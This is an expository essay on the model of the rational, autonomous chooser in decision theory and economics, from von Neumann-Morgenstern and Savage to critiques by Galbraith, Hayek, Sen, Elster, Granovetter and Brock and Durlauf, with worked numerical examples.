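# Rational autonomy in decision theory and economics, and its ecological and relational critics

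## The independent chooser in decision theory and economics, 1944 to 1977

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with certain beliefs and desires chooses, or ought to choose, among its options. Economics works with much the same agent, which is usually a person but may be a firm or a machine. Both fields assume that the agent is distinct from other agents and from its surroundings, has its own preferences before it chooses, and acts on them consistently. Rational autonomy is a convenient name for this assumption.

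Many writers have objected to the model of the separate chooser. Feminist philosophers point out that nobody becomes a chooser without years of care, and ecological thinkers point out that every chooser depends on soil, air and water. Sociologists and experimental economists have argued that institutions shape what people want and do, and some AI researchers now raise similar doubts about machines. Whether the model survives these objections may depend on how it is used. They matter less when an economist forecasts the price of fish than when one tells a government which policy will make people better off. The model's survival also depends on what it contains, because some of what the critics attack belongs to the mathematics and some of it economists added for their own purposes.

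### Four axioms and a number

The modern theory dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists had used a number, called utility, to express how much a person wants something. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, economists known as ordinalists wanted to give up the number and keep only the ranking, which might show that a person prefers tea to coffee but not by how much. This was a problem for anyone who wanted to weigh risks, because a weighted average needs quantities.

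The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show why a ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare gambles by their averages. One gamble gives even odds of outcomes ranked 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes ranked 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers express only an order, we can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing that order. The averages are then 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

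The philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a solution in 1926, and von Neumann rediscovered it. A person's choices among gambles show how much risk she will take to get one thing instead of another, and from this we can work out not just her ranking but the distances between the things she ranks. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, an online teaching handbook, describes the change as a move from Bernoulli's older utility of wealth to a utility of lotteries, which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from assumptions about preference. A lottery here is any option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities.

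There are four assumptions, or axioms. In the version of LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on an internet forum, they come to this for any lotteries L, M and N:

1. Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, or prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if M is at least as good as L in the agent's eyes, and N at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
3. Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, there is some mixture of L and N that the agent finds exactly as good as M.
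4. Independence: M is at least as good as L exactly when putting M in the place of L inside a larger lottery, with all else unchanged, leaves that lottery at least as good.

The fourth axiom, called independence, concerns lotteries rather than freedom from other people's influence. A person who asks her mother's opinion before every decision can still satisfy it. Under the axiom, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water, because the chance of water is the same in both and gives her no reason to reverse her preference.

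Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four, we can attach a number u to every outcome such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Suppose a woman ranks three jobs, with A above B and B above C. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 and look for the gamble between A and C that she finds as good as getting B for certain. If that gamble is a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, then u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which places B a little over halfway from the worst job to the best on her scale.

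The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer. If we had set u(C) = 5 and u(A) = 10, u(B) would have been 8, and every comparison of gambles would have stayed the same. We therefore cannot use these numbers to compare how strongly two people feel about an option. Two people may agree on every ranking and every gamble, and their measured utilities would not show that one finds the best option a dream come true while the other finds it, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "just the best of a bad lot".

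### Why accept the axioms?

All four can be disputed. Completeness is trivial if a preference is just a disposition to choose, as in the economists' theory of revealed preference, because a person who must choose will choose something. It is much less obvious if a preference is a judgment that one thing is better than another. Many philosophers think rationality does not require everyone to have a view on, for example, whether it is better for two more people in the world to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself.

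Some philosophers argue against transitivity with cases in which a different feature stands out in each comparison. A buyer who compares the first car with the second by speed, the second with the third by safety, and the third with the first by beauty may end up with circular preferences. John Broome replies that how good a fully described car is cannot depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the buyer sees the car, that change belongs in the description.

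The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, of which Donald Davidson and colleagues gave an early version in 1955. Suppose a man owns A. He finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. He has no reason to refuse to trade A for B, and then B for C. If a dealer then offers him A in return for C and a pound, he will accept, provided the pound is small enough to him, because he prefers A to C. He now owns A again but is a pound poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

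The money-pump argument assumes that the trader accepts each trade on its own merits. Someone who foresaw the whole sequence might decline the first offer, and philosophers still work on versions that close this gap. Even a version that succeeded would show only that circular preferences can leave a person worse off by his own standards. It would not show where his preferences came from or whether they do him any good. A person whose consistent preferences all came from his neighbours would be as safe from the pump as someone who formed his alone.

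### Savage's person and his small worlds

The lotteries of 1944 come with stated probabilities. Most decisions do not, and the American statistician Leonard Savage set out to build a theory that did not require them to be given. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, builds the theory from three elements. A state is a description of the world that omits nothing relevant. A consequence is "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

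His own example is an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside it. The cook can do three things with it:

| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
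| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

Savage put no numbers in the table, but suppose the cook values the six-egg omelet at 10, the five-egg omelet at 8 and the ruined breakfast at 0, and that washing a saucer subtracts 1 and wasting a good egg subtracts 0.5. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has the highest expected utility if she thinks the chance that it is rotten is below 12.5%. Using the saucer is best between 12.5% and 60%, and throwing the egg away is best above 60%.

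Savage derived both a utility function and a "personal" probability from seven postulates about the chooser's preferences among acts. On his account, if she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she thinks the first more probable. One of the postulates resembles the independence axiom, and Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and said he knew of no other rule of decision outside logic, except perhaps the ordering of preferences, that people accept so readily.

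Savage's framework assumes that a person's choice does not affect the state of the world. An egg is rotten or not, whatever the cook does. The framework also assumes that the state of the world does not affect how the person ranks consequences. Savage saw that this looks false and responded by describing consequences in more detail. A man who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic will want the racket if he hears that there is no water nearby. For Savage, the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than possession of the racket itself. The man's ranking of those consequences stays fixed. The theory also treats what we would ordinarily call a chain of decisions as a single choice of a plan that covers every contingency.

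Taken literally, this means that a person should survey every possible policy for the rest of his life and pick one today. Savage called the idea "utterly ridiculous", and thought that people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He proposed to apply the theory to "small worlds", simplified situations that leave out most distinctions, in which people can look before they leap. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a large world as one with problems that nobody can deal with before they arise. Savage could give no general rule for selecting a small world and left the choice to judgment and experience.

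Savage showed why the choice of small world matters, however. In his example, Jones may buy a sedan or a convertible, or keep his thousand dollars. Each looks like a sure thing, but the convertible's worth to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. A consequence in the small world is therefore an uncertain act in the larger one. Suppose Jones thinks the holiday has a 50% chance, and the convertible is worth 3 to him with the holiday and 1 without. A ticket that wins him the car if the holiday comes off is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, and a ticket that wins it if the holiday falls through is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. An observer who assumes the car has a fixed value will see that Jones values the first ticket three times as much as the second, and will conclude that he puts the chance of the holiday at 75%. Savage showed that such errors can arise even where every choice in the small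 world obeys all seven postulates, so consistent choices do not prove that the small world was well chosen.

### Tastes as data

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) and Savage required an agent's preferences to be consistent but gave them no other special standing. Economists gave them a further role through the principle of consumer sovereignty, which holds that consumers' wants should decide what an economy produces, and that each consumer's own preferences are the standard for judging how well it serves her. Economists therefore use preferences both to explain behaviour and to evaluate it, and Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls tastes intractable yet indispensable to both tasks.

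In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker, both of the University of Chicago, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much alike in everyone. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for all who look at them. Economists would then have to explain every difference in behaviour by prices and incomes, however subtle their form. On the usual view, which Stigler and Becker found unsatisfactory, economists stop once they have traced behaviour to a difference in tastes, and leave that difference to other disciplines such as psychology or anthropology.

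To make this work they changed what people have preferences about. A household does not want records or concert tickets as such. It wants "commodities" like the appreciation of music, and produces them from bought goods, its own time and its skills. Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, which sounds like a plain case of changing tastes. In Stigler and Becker's version the taste never moves. The amount of appreciation M that a listener gets in year j depends on the hours t he spends and on his stock of musical skill S:

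M_j = M(t_j, S_j), where S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

Past listening and education both build a listener's skill at appreciating music. The cost to him of one more unit of appreciation, its "shadow price", is w/MP − A, where w is his hourly wage, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour of listening adds, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save him later. As his skill grows, each hour adds more appreciation, so the shadow price tends to fall and he consumes more music.

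Heroin works the opposite way. Each dose lowers the user's future capacity for euphoria, so the term A adds to the price of euphoria instead of reducing it, and he gets less of it. If his demand for euphoria hardly responds to price, he needs more and more heroin to get even that smaller amount, and an outsider sees a growing habit. Stigler and Becker also concluded that a user who correctly foresees the harm has more utility with the drug than he would if somebody stopped him from using it. This conclusion applies consumer sovereignty fully to a case that most people would consider an exception.

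They admitted that their thesis could not be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by its results. It is also hard to refute, because almost any change in behaviour can be attributed to an unmeasured change in skill or "consumption capital". Their claim that tastes are the same for everyone is easier to test. A discussion paper that borrowed their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), reports an experiment that randomly changed people's opportunities and tracked their competitiveness, confidence and attitude to risk. These differed considerably between people at any one time, which counts against the claim, at least if one accepts them as measures of taste.

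The 1977 paper is also less individualist than its reputation suggests. The formula includes education, and the list of habit-forming goods includes "close contact with some persons" alongside cigarettes and alcohol. In Stigler and Becker's model, society shapes the consumer by shaping his capital, and they reserve the word "tastes" for whatever remains constant underneath.

### Non-tuism and the market

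In 1910 the English economist Philip Wicksteed rejected the description of the economic agent as selfish, which critics often use. In a passage included in Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on “non-tuism” in economic relations*, he wrote that the mark of an economic relation is "not its 'egoism,' but its 'non-tuism'", from the Latin *tu*, "you". For the purposes of an exchange, each party takes no interest in the other's interests, but may care a great deal about third parties. The treasurer of an orphanage who beats down the price of coal acts for the children, not for herself, but she is a perfect non-tuist towards the coal merchant. Wicksteed thought of economic relations as a machine by which people further their purposes "whatever they may be", as he put it in a passage on the Foundation for Economic Education's website, and saw no need for a special psychology of Economic Man.

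The philosopher David Gauthier later spelled out what non-tuism does for economic theory in *No Need for Morality* (1982), which lists the conditions of a perfectly competitive market. People own their goods and labour and use them as they please. Nobody can consume what someone else consumes. Utility functions are independent, so nobody gains or loses merely because someone else does, although Gauthier notes that Wicksteed's weaker condition is enough. There are also no externalities, that is, no effects on people who have not agreed to them, such as factory smoke or the free light a lighthouse gives passing ships.

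Under these conditions, economists can prove that the market moves to an equilibrium, in which each person's behaviour is the best response to everyone else's. They can also prove that this equilibrium is an optimum, in which nobody can be better off without somebody being worse off. Gauthier concluded that morality is unnecessary in such a market, and that each person in it is "a Robinson Crusoe", who treats prices as Crusoe treats the weather on his island. He did not think the whole world was like this. Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, describes the starting point of Gauthier's later book *Morals by Agreement* as an agent who is "self-interested (non-tuist)". This description equates self-interest with non-tuism, which Wicksteed had carefully distinguished.

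### A lake with five users

The good result can fail if one of Gauthier's conditions is removed. For example, five people fish in a lake that nobody owns. Each unit of fish is worth 12 minus the total number of units all five take, so each person's catch lowers the value of everyone else's. This effect is an externality.

If four of the five users together take R, the fifth earns x(12 − R − x) by taking x, and this is highest when x is half of 12 − R. If the others take 2 each, R is 8, and her best choice is also 2. The same holds for all five, so no user gains by changing her own choice alone. Game theorists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

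| Choices | Total taken | Worth of a unit | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 each |
| All five take 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 7.2 each |
| Four take 1.2, one takes 3.6 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 12.96 for the one, 4.32 for each of the others |

All five would earn more by taking 1.2 each, the equal share that earns them the most. But this restraint is unstable, because if four take 1.2, R is 4.8 and the fifth does best by taking 3.6, which raises her earnings from 7.2 to 12.96. Each of the five can work this out, so the calculation that serves Crusoe well alone on his island leaves them earning 4 each.

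It would be wrong to blame the axioms for this. Suppose that every user wanted the five of them together to earn as much as possible, and cared nothing about her own share. These are consistent preferences too, and an agent who has them can maximise expected utility like any other. With them, taking 1.2 each is a Nash equilibrium, since any change by one user would lower the joint earnings. The overfishing comes from interests that are separate, in a setting that is shared. (Gauthier's own remedy, which he called constrained maximisation, keeps the interests separate and changes how the agent reasons.)

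### Four claims under one name

Rational autonomy combines at least four claims: that an agent's preferences are given, that its interests are separate from those of others, that it stands apart from its world, and that its preferences have authority. A critic may refute one without refuting the others, so it matters which ones the axioms require.

The four axioms require little of preferences beyond an ordering that stays fixed while we use it. A woman can satisfy all four today even if advertisers talked her into every one of her wants last week. Economists add the assumption that preferences are exogenous, meaning that they take preferences as given and do not explain them by the situation or society under study. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (Davidson and colleagues, 1955) makes the same assumption when it asks how to get from individual preferences to those of a social group,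 "supposing the preference patterns of the individuals" to be given. This is harmless enough as a division of labour, but it becomes a substantive claim once somebody concludes that the society has no effect on the preferences.

The axioms of decision theory do not require separate interests. Savage's list of possible consequences includes the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. The theory of exchange does assume non-tuism, meaning that traders take no interest in each other's interests, because the proof that markets reach an optimum relies on it.

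Whether the axioms set the agent apart from its world depends on whose axioms we mean. Those of 1944 concern lotteries and do not include a world. Savage's framework builds in a kind of separation: the states do not depend on the act, and the ranking of consequences does not depend on the state. His person also reasons without effort. Savage noted that such a person cannot be in doubt about any mathematical proposition that logic can settle, so he knows every digit of π. Savage considered defining "the world" as the entire past, present and future history of the universe, which would have to include the chooser and his choice, but set this definition aside as too vague. AI researchers later studied the problem of a chooser inside the world it models, which they called embedded agency. Savage's separation, however, applies within a model of one decision, and a person can use such a model without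 believing that she could live without other people or rain.

Finally, the axioms do not give a person's preferences authority. An arsonist with consistent preferences satisfies them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Economists add authority through consumer sovereignty, and they give it to the same preference ordering they use to explain behaviour. Amartya Sen objected to this double use in 1977, the year Stigler and Becker published their paper.

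### Five jobs

People have put this model to five uses, and a failure in one need not be a failure in the others. If experimenters find that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the model fails to describe her. Someone who uses it as a standard of rational choice may still reply that her preferences are at fault and that she should correct them.

1. Describing individuals. The model succeeds here if actual people choose as the axioms predict. Savage expected only a "crude and shallow" theory on this reading, though a handy one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, doubts about its accuracy began in the middle of the twentieth century, and psychologists and economists have added experimental evidence since the mid-1960s.

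2. Predicting groups. Here the standard is whether the model gets prices, quantities or catches right, even if it is wrong about the individuals. Stigler and Becker had this use in mind. They predicted, for instance, that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would do little to reduce its use by addicts and would mostly take money from them. Savage noted that the theory might fit families, corporations or nations even better than persons.

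3. Saying how one ought to choose. This was Savage's own main use for his postulates, "to police my own decisions for consistency". No experiment can refute the model in this role, but a good reason for breaking an axiom could. Savage conceded that he had no real argument against a man who preferred his own taste to the postulates. He could only report that when he noticed a circle in his own preferences he felt uncomfortable, much as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and had no trouble reversing one of them.

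4. Measuring welfare. An economist who counts people as better off when they get more of what they prefer relies on the authority of preferences, and the axioms do not supply it. They also do not allow her to add up the gains of one person and the losses of another. The optimum in Gauthier's market avoids that problem, since it asks only whether someone could gain while nobody loses, but most real policies have losers.

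5. Specifying artificial agents. An engineer can build a machine to maximise expected utility, and then the preferences really are given in advance, because she wrote them. Whether the model describes anybody no longer matters. What matters is how such a machine behaves once it shares a lake, a market or a road with people and with other machines.

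## Objections that society shapes preferences, 1958 to 1985

Economists had heard versions of this objection long before 1958. In *Why Is Economics Not an Evolutionary Science?* (1898), the American economist Thorstein Veblen mocked economists for portraying a person as a "homogeneous globule of desire of happiness" that outside forces move but never change. He wanted them to study how habits and institutions form people over time. In *The Great Transformation*, published in 1944, the same year as von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that kinship, custom and religion governed production and exchange in most past societies, and that the self-regulating market was a nineteenth-century creation. On this view, the calculating trader whom economists treat as universal belongs mainly to one period of history. Later critics directed these broad objections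 at particular assumptions of the model.

### Wants that production creates

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the use of preferences to measure welfare. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society* (1958), he asked why a rich country should still treat more production as urgent. He argued that the usual answer, that consumers want the goods, fails if the production also creates the wants.

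Galbraith thought production creates wants in two ways. People see what their neighbours have bought and want it too, and producers advertise. He called this the dependence effect. In a later edition of The Affluent Society, he put American advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he allowed that not all of it went to creating wants.

Galbraith did not object to wants merely because they were silly or immoral. If demons filled a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, there would be every reason to applaud his search for them. It would be different if the man had bred the demons himself and each purchase stirred them to greater effort. According to Econlib, an online economics library, many readers liked the book because they mistook it for an attack on "conspicuous consumption", Veblen's term for buying things to display wealth.

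Galbraith's argument depends on how much wants grow when output rises. Suppose that people have 100 units of goods and want 120, and that we measure their discontent by the gap. Output then rises by 20. If wants stay the same, the gap closes. If wants rise by 5, the gap shrinks to 5. The extra output achieves nothing only if wants rise by the full 20. Galbraith cautiously concluded that economists can no longer assume that welfare is greater at a higher level of production, because it may be the same. But to show that it is the same, he would have needed to measure how fast wants grow. Advertising budgets are not a measure of this, since firms would also spend heavily if they were only taking customers from each other.

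The economist Friedrich Hayek, a leading defender of free markets, replied to Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). Hayek accepted that society creates most wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. He wrote that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original" with him. Schools try to instil such tastes, and sometimes employ writers to do it. Hayek argued that if Galbraith were right, all literature would be worth little.

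This example also counts against Galbraith's narrower claim, because novels create the taste that they satisfy. Measuring welfare by the gap between what people want and what they have would wrongly imply that a reader who discovers Austen gains nothing, because the reader had no unsatisfied want for her books beforehand.

Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each one competes with all the others and with the example of the consumer's friends and neighbours. Hayek offered no more data on this than Galbraith had, and producers' ability to determine wants may well differ from one product to another. He did establish that a defender of consumer sovereignty can drop the assumption of exogenous preferences and still treat preferences as authoritative, since a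 want may deserve respect wherever it came from.

### Commitment and the utility function

Galbraith and Hayek both assumed that people choose what they want for themselves. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen questioned this in *Rational Fools* (1977). He began with Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 made it the first principle of economics that every agent acts only from self-interest. Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general, and described the typical man of his century as an "impure egoist". He adopted the principle because he thought it close enough to the truth in war and trade, and because he wanted to answer the abstract question of how far self-seeking would serve the general good.

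Edgeworth argued that competition among egoists leads to an outcome in what economists now call the core. Such an outcome is an optimum, nobody is worse off than without trade, and no group could do better by trading only among themselves. Sen pointed out that a person who starts with nothing may still have next to nothing in the core. He also objected that Edgeworth had considered only concern for oneself and concern for everybody, and had left out the claims of families, friends, local communities and social classes, which lie between the two.

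Sen divided concern for others into sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern that affects your own welfare. If the news that guards are torturing a prisoner makes you ill, stopping them relieves your own distress as well as his. Your concern is commitment if the news leaves you no worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. In the clearest cases of commitment, a person knowingly chooses an act that will leave her with less welfare than another she could choose.

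Economists can handle sympathy fairly easily by making one person's utility depend on another's welfare, although this breaks the assumption of non-tuism if the two are trading with each other. Commitment is harder to handle because it separates choice from welfare, which economists represent with a single ordering. Sen complained, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that the same ordering must also represent a person's interests and his idea of what should be done. He wrote that a man with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". According to the abstract of *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen proposed replacing the single ordering with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of preference orderings. A smoker who wishes she wanted cigarettes less has such a metaranking.

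Economists reply that the axioms do not require utility to stand for selfish pleasure, so a theorist can put any consistent motive into the utility function. In the earlier example of a lake with five users, a user who overfishes while the others take only 1.2 units each earns 5.76 more than if she also took 1.2. Suppose she has promised to take only 1.2, and keeps her promise out of duty even though she knows the extra money would make her happier. The economist can give promise-keeping a utility of more than 5.76, the amount she gives up, so that keeping her promise maximises her utility.

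This argument refutes the idea that committed people must be irrational, but Sen had anticipated it. In what he called an "enchanted world of definitions", where preference is defined by choice and utility by preference, an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility as long as they are consistent.

The reply costs the theory some of its power to explain. If the woman breaks her promise instead, the economist concludes that promise-keeping was worth less than 5.76 to her. He can fit either choice, so he has predicted neither. To predict anything he must fix the number in advance. Suppose he sets it at 6, and a rise in the price of fish then makes every catch worth 10% more. The temptation grows from 5.76 to about 6.34, and she should start to overfish. That is a real prediction, and it would fail if she regards a promise as binding at any likely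 price. But it comes from an added assumption about the size and stability of her motive, not from the claim that she maximises utility. (Later experiments, in which payments changed people's motives, put assumptions of this kind in doubt.)

Sen granted that the requirement of consistency has "surprising cutting power", since economists can derive general features of demand from it. But it is hard to test. Someone who picks fish on Monday and meat on Tuesday may be inconsistent, like variety, or have changed her tastes overnight. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory could not be refuted, some who thought it had survived so far, and others who thought it plainly false.

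A theorist can also keep choices consistent by describing the options in more detail. Sen later gave the example of a polite guest who takes an apple when the basket holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one. The guest seems to prefer an apple to nothing in the first case and nothing to an apple in the second. The contradiction disappears if "taking the last apple" counts as a separate option, as in Savage's treatment of the tennis racket. Each repair leaves fewer choices that could count against the theory.

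The problem is more serious when economists measure welfare. They would count keeping the promise as a benefit to the woman of more than 5.76, although by assumption she gave up welfare to keep it. An economist who includes every motive in the utility function therefore cannot infer welfare from choices. He needs other evidence, and Sen thought such evidence existed.

### Sour grapes

Measuring a person's welfare by whether she gets what she wants is a problem if she has learned to want very little, even when she chooses what she thinks is best for herself. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took up this case in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, because he does not want them. Elster asked why we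 should use people's wants as the standard when their lack of options may have produced those wants. Preferences like the fox's are known as adaptive preferences.

Decision theory treats a person's options and her ranking of them as separate inputs, but the fox's ranking depends on his options. This matters whenever the options change. Suppose that a farm labourer who cannot leave her village prefers it to the city. A road opens, her preference changes, and she moves. The move was a loss by her old ranking and a gain by her new one. Both rankings may satisfy all the axioms, so we cannot judge by consistency whether the road made her better off. Hayek showed, in his reply to Galbraith, that a socially formed want can matter, but that does not settle the question here because two such wants conflict.

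Elster did not treat every change of preference as suspect. The main distinctions in his account are these:

| How the want changes | Example | Is the new want autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation: frustration makes the person think less of what she cannot have, without her noticing | The fox and the grapes | No |
| Learning: the person tries an option and comes to know it | The labourer lives in the city for some years and finds that she likes it | Usually |
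| Character planning: the person deliberately trains herself to want what she can have | A Stoic schools himself to be content with little | It can be |
| Manipulation: other people shape her wants for their own purposes | Rulers persuade their subjects to accept their lot | No |

Elster suggested ways to tell adaptive preferences from those formed by learning or deliberate character planning. Someone who has learned to like the city will still like it if she has to return to the village, whereas a preference that changes back with her surroundings was probably an adaptation. People who adapt tend to belittle the options they lack, while people who plan their characters tend to think better of the options they have. Elster also warned against concluding that rulers manipulated the poor into resignation just because they benefit from it.

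Elster had no full definition of autonomy. He treated autonomous wants as those that remain after we remove the ones that arose in a suspect way. His partial test was whether a person is free both to do something and not to do it. If she is, necessity cannot explain why she wants to do it, but an advertisement still might, so passing the test does not prove that her want is autonomous.

One reply to Elster is that adjustment is often sensible. A man who can no longer run and takes up chess with enthusiasm has not made a mistake. Elster could call this character planning, but then good and bad adjustment differ in a mental process that other people cannot observe, and perhaps the man himself cannot either. Another reply is that an economist or official who is allowed to set aside people's actual preferences needs a standard for doing so, and may simply use his own tastes. Feminist philosophers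 met this difficulty when they applied Elster's idea to women who accept deprivation. Elster's partial test suggests the fairly modest answer of widening people's options and seeing what they choose, instead of overruling what they say they want. The results may be slow, since old habits can outlast the conditions that produced them.

### Trust between people who know each other

Galbraith and Elster examined how society shapes a person's preferences. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter thought that such theories leave the chooser almost as isolated as before. Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, criticised two opposite pictures of the actor. Economists usually assume an "undersocialised" actor, who pursues his own interest and hardly notices his relations with others. The sociologist Dennis Wrong had complained in 1961 that his colleagues imagined an "oversocialised"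 actor, who has absorbed society's norms so thoroughly that he obeys them without effort. Granovetter observed that both actors decide alone. Once the oversocialised actor has learned society's habits, his friends and colleagues have no further effect on him. An economist can even include those habits in the actor's utility function, since utility theory doesn't specify where utilities come from.

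Granovetter used the problem of trust, or why people who pursue their own interests don't constantly cheat each other, to show what both pictures miss. Some economists answered that contracts, deferred pay and similar arrangements make cheating unprofitable. Granovetter called these arrangements a substitute for trust, and expected people restrained by nothing else to look for clever ways around them. Others, like Kenneth Arrow, appealed to a general morality that societies have developed. Granovetter agreed that some such morality exists, since without it nobody would hand a petrol station attendant a $20 bill for five dollars' worth of fuel. But he thought it was the main explanation only for dealings like leaving a tip in a distant roadside restaurant, where the parties are strangers, will not meet again, and have no mutual acquaintances who might hear of it.

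Granovetter argued that trust comes mostly from particular relationships. Information from one's own past dealings with someone is easy to get, detailed and reliable. The other party also wants to keep the business, and over time the two may come to expect honesty from each other for reasons that are no longer economic. Granovetter compared a fire in a theatre with a fire in a house. The theatre crowd faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better to run whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone walked. Families in burning houses do not trample each other, because each member trusts the others not to.

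He thought that personal ties could support fraud as well as honesty, and that the structure of the network decides which results. An embezzler needs his employer's trust, and members of a group that rigs bids need to trust one another. Diamond merchants seal large deals with a handshake because they all know and watch each other, but insiders have also committed many thefts in the trade.

Granovetter contrasted this with the view of Oliver Williamson, an economist who argued that firms bring complicated, repeated transactions in-house because managers can settle disputes by giving orders. If so, there should be more order inside firms than between them. Granovetter cited a study by Melville Dalton in which department heads worked together to evade their own company's audits. He also cited Robert Eccles, who interviewed nearly 150 managers in 13 companies, many of whom thought internal deals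 were harder than external ones. This evidence counts against a general rule but does not establish a new one. Granovetter admitted that no representative sample of firms had accounts as detailed as Dalton's.

Economists can reply that much of this is ordinary self-interest. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to be honest, and Granovetter himself included that reason in his list. He did not want to give up rational choice and called it "a good working hypothesis". A manager who dodges an audit seems irrational if we assume he wants to maximise the firm's profit, but not if he wants status and approval from the people around him. Granovetter rejected the assumption that one can explain such a person apart from his relationships. Granovetter (2005) defined social embeddedness as the extent to which economic action depends on actions or institutions that are not economic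 in content or purpose. On this view, an economist who wants to predict cheating must find out who knows whom as well as what each person stands to gain. Granovetter gave no general rule for predicting which networks will produce trust and which will produce fraud.

### Social influence inside the model

Economists can also build social influence into their models. In Brock and Durlauf's (2001) model, from *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, each person chooses between two options, such as smoking and not smoking. We can code the options as +1 and −1 and write m for the average choice, so m = 0 means an even split. A person's payoff from an option has three parts: a private bias h, which is the same for everyone; a random private element, which differs between people; and a social part, which is larger the more other people choose the same option. J measures the strength of the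 social part, and β is higher when the random element varies less.

Under the model's assumption about how the random element varies, the probability that a person chooses +1 is

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm)))

The average choice is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which works out as tanh(βh + βJm). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. If people's expectations about each other are correct, the average they expect must equal the average they produce:

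m = tanh(βh + βJm)

Without private bias, h is 0 and this becomes m = tanh(βJm). If βJ is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. If βJ is above 1, there are three solutions. With βJ = 1.5, they are 0 and about ±0.86, so 50%, 93% or 7% of people choose +1.

The even split is unstable. Suppose 60% happen to choose +1 at first, and people then respond to the share they last saw. The share rises to about 65%, then 71%, 77% and 84%, and settles at 93%. If it had started at 40%, it would have fallen to 7%. Smoking could therefore be nearly universal in one town and rare in another, even if people in both towns had identical private tastes.

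A private bias does not always remove the second outcome:

| βJ | Share who would choose +1 without social influence | Stable shares choosing +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 93% or 7% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 95% or 10% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 97% |

In the third row, most people would choose +1 if they ignored each other, but there is also a stable outcome in which nine out of ten choose −1. Each person in that outcome is choosing the best option for herself given what the others do. This outcome disappears only when more than about 60% of people would choose +1 without social influence.

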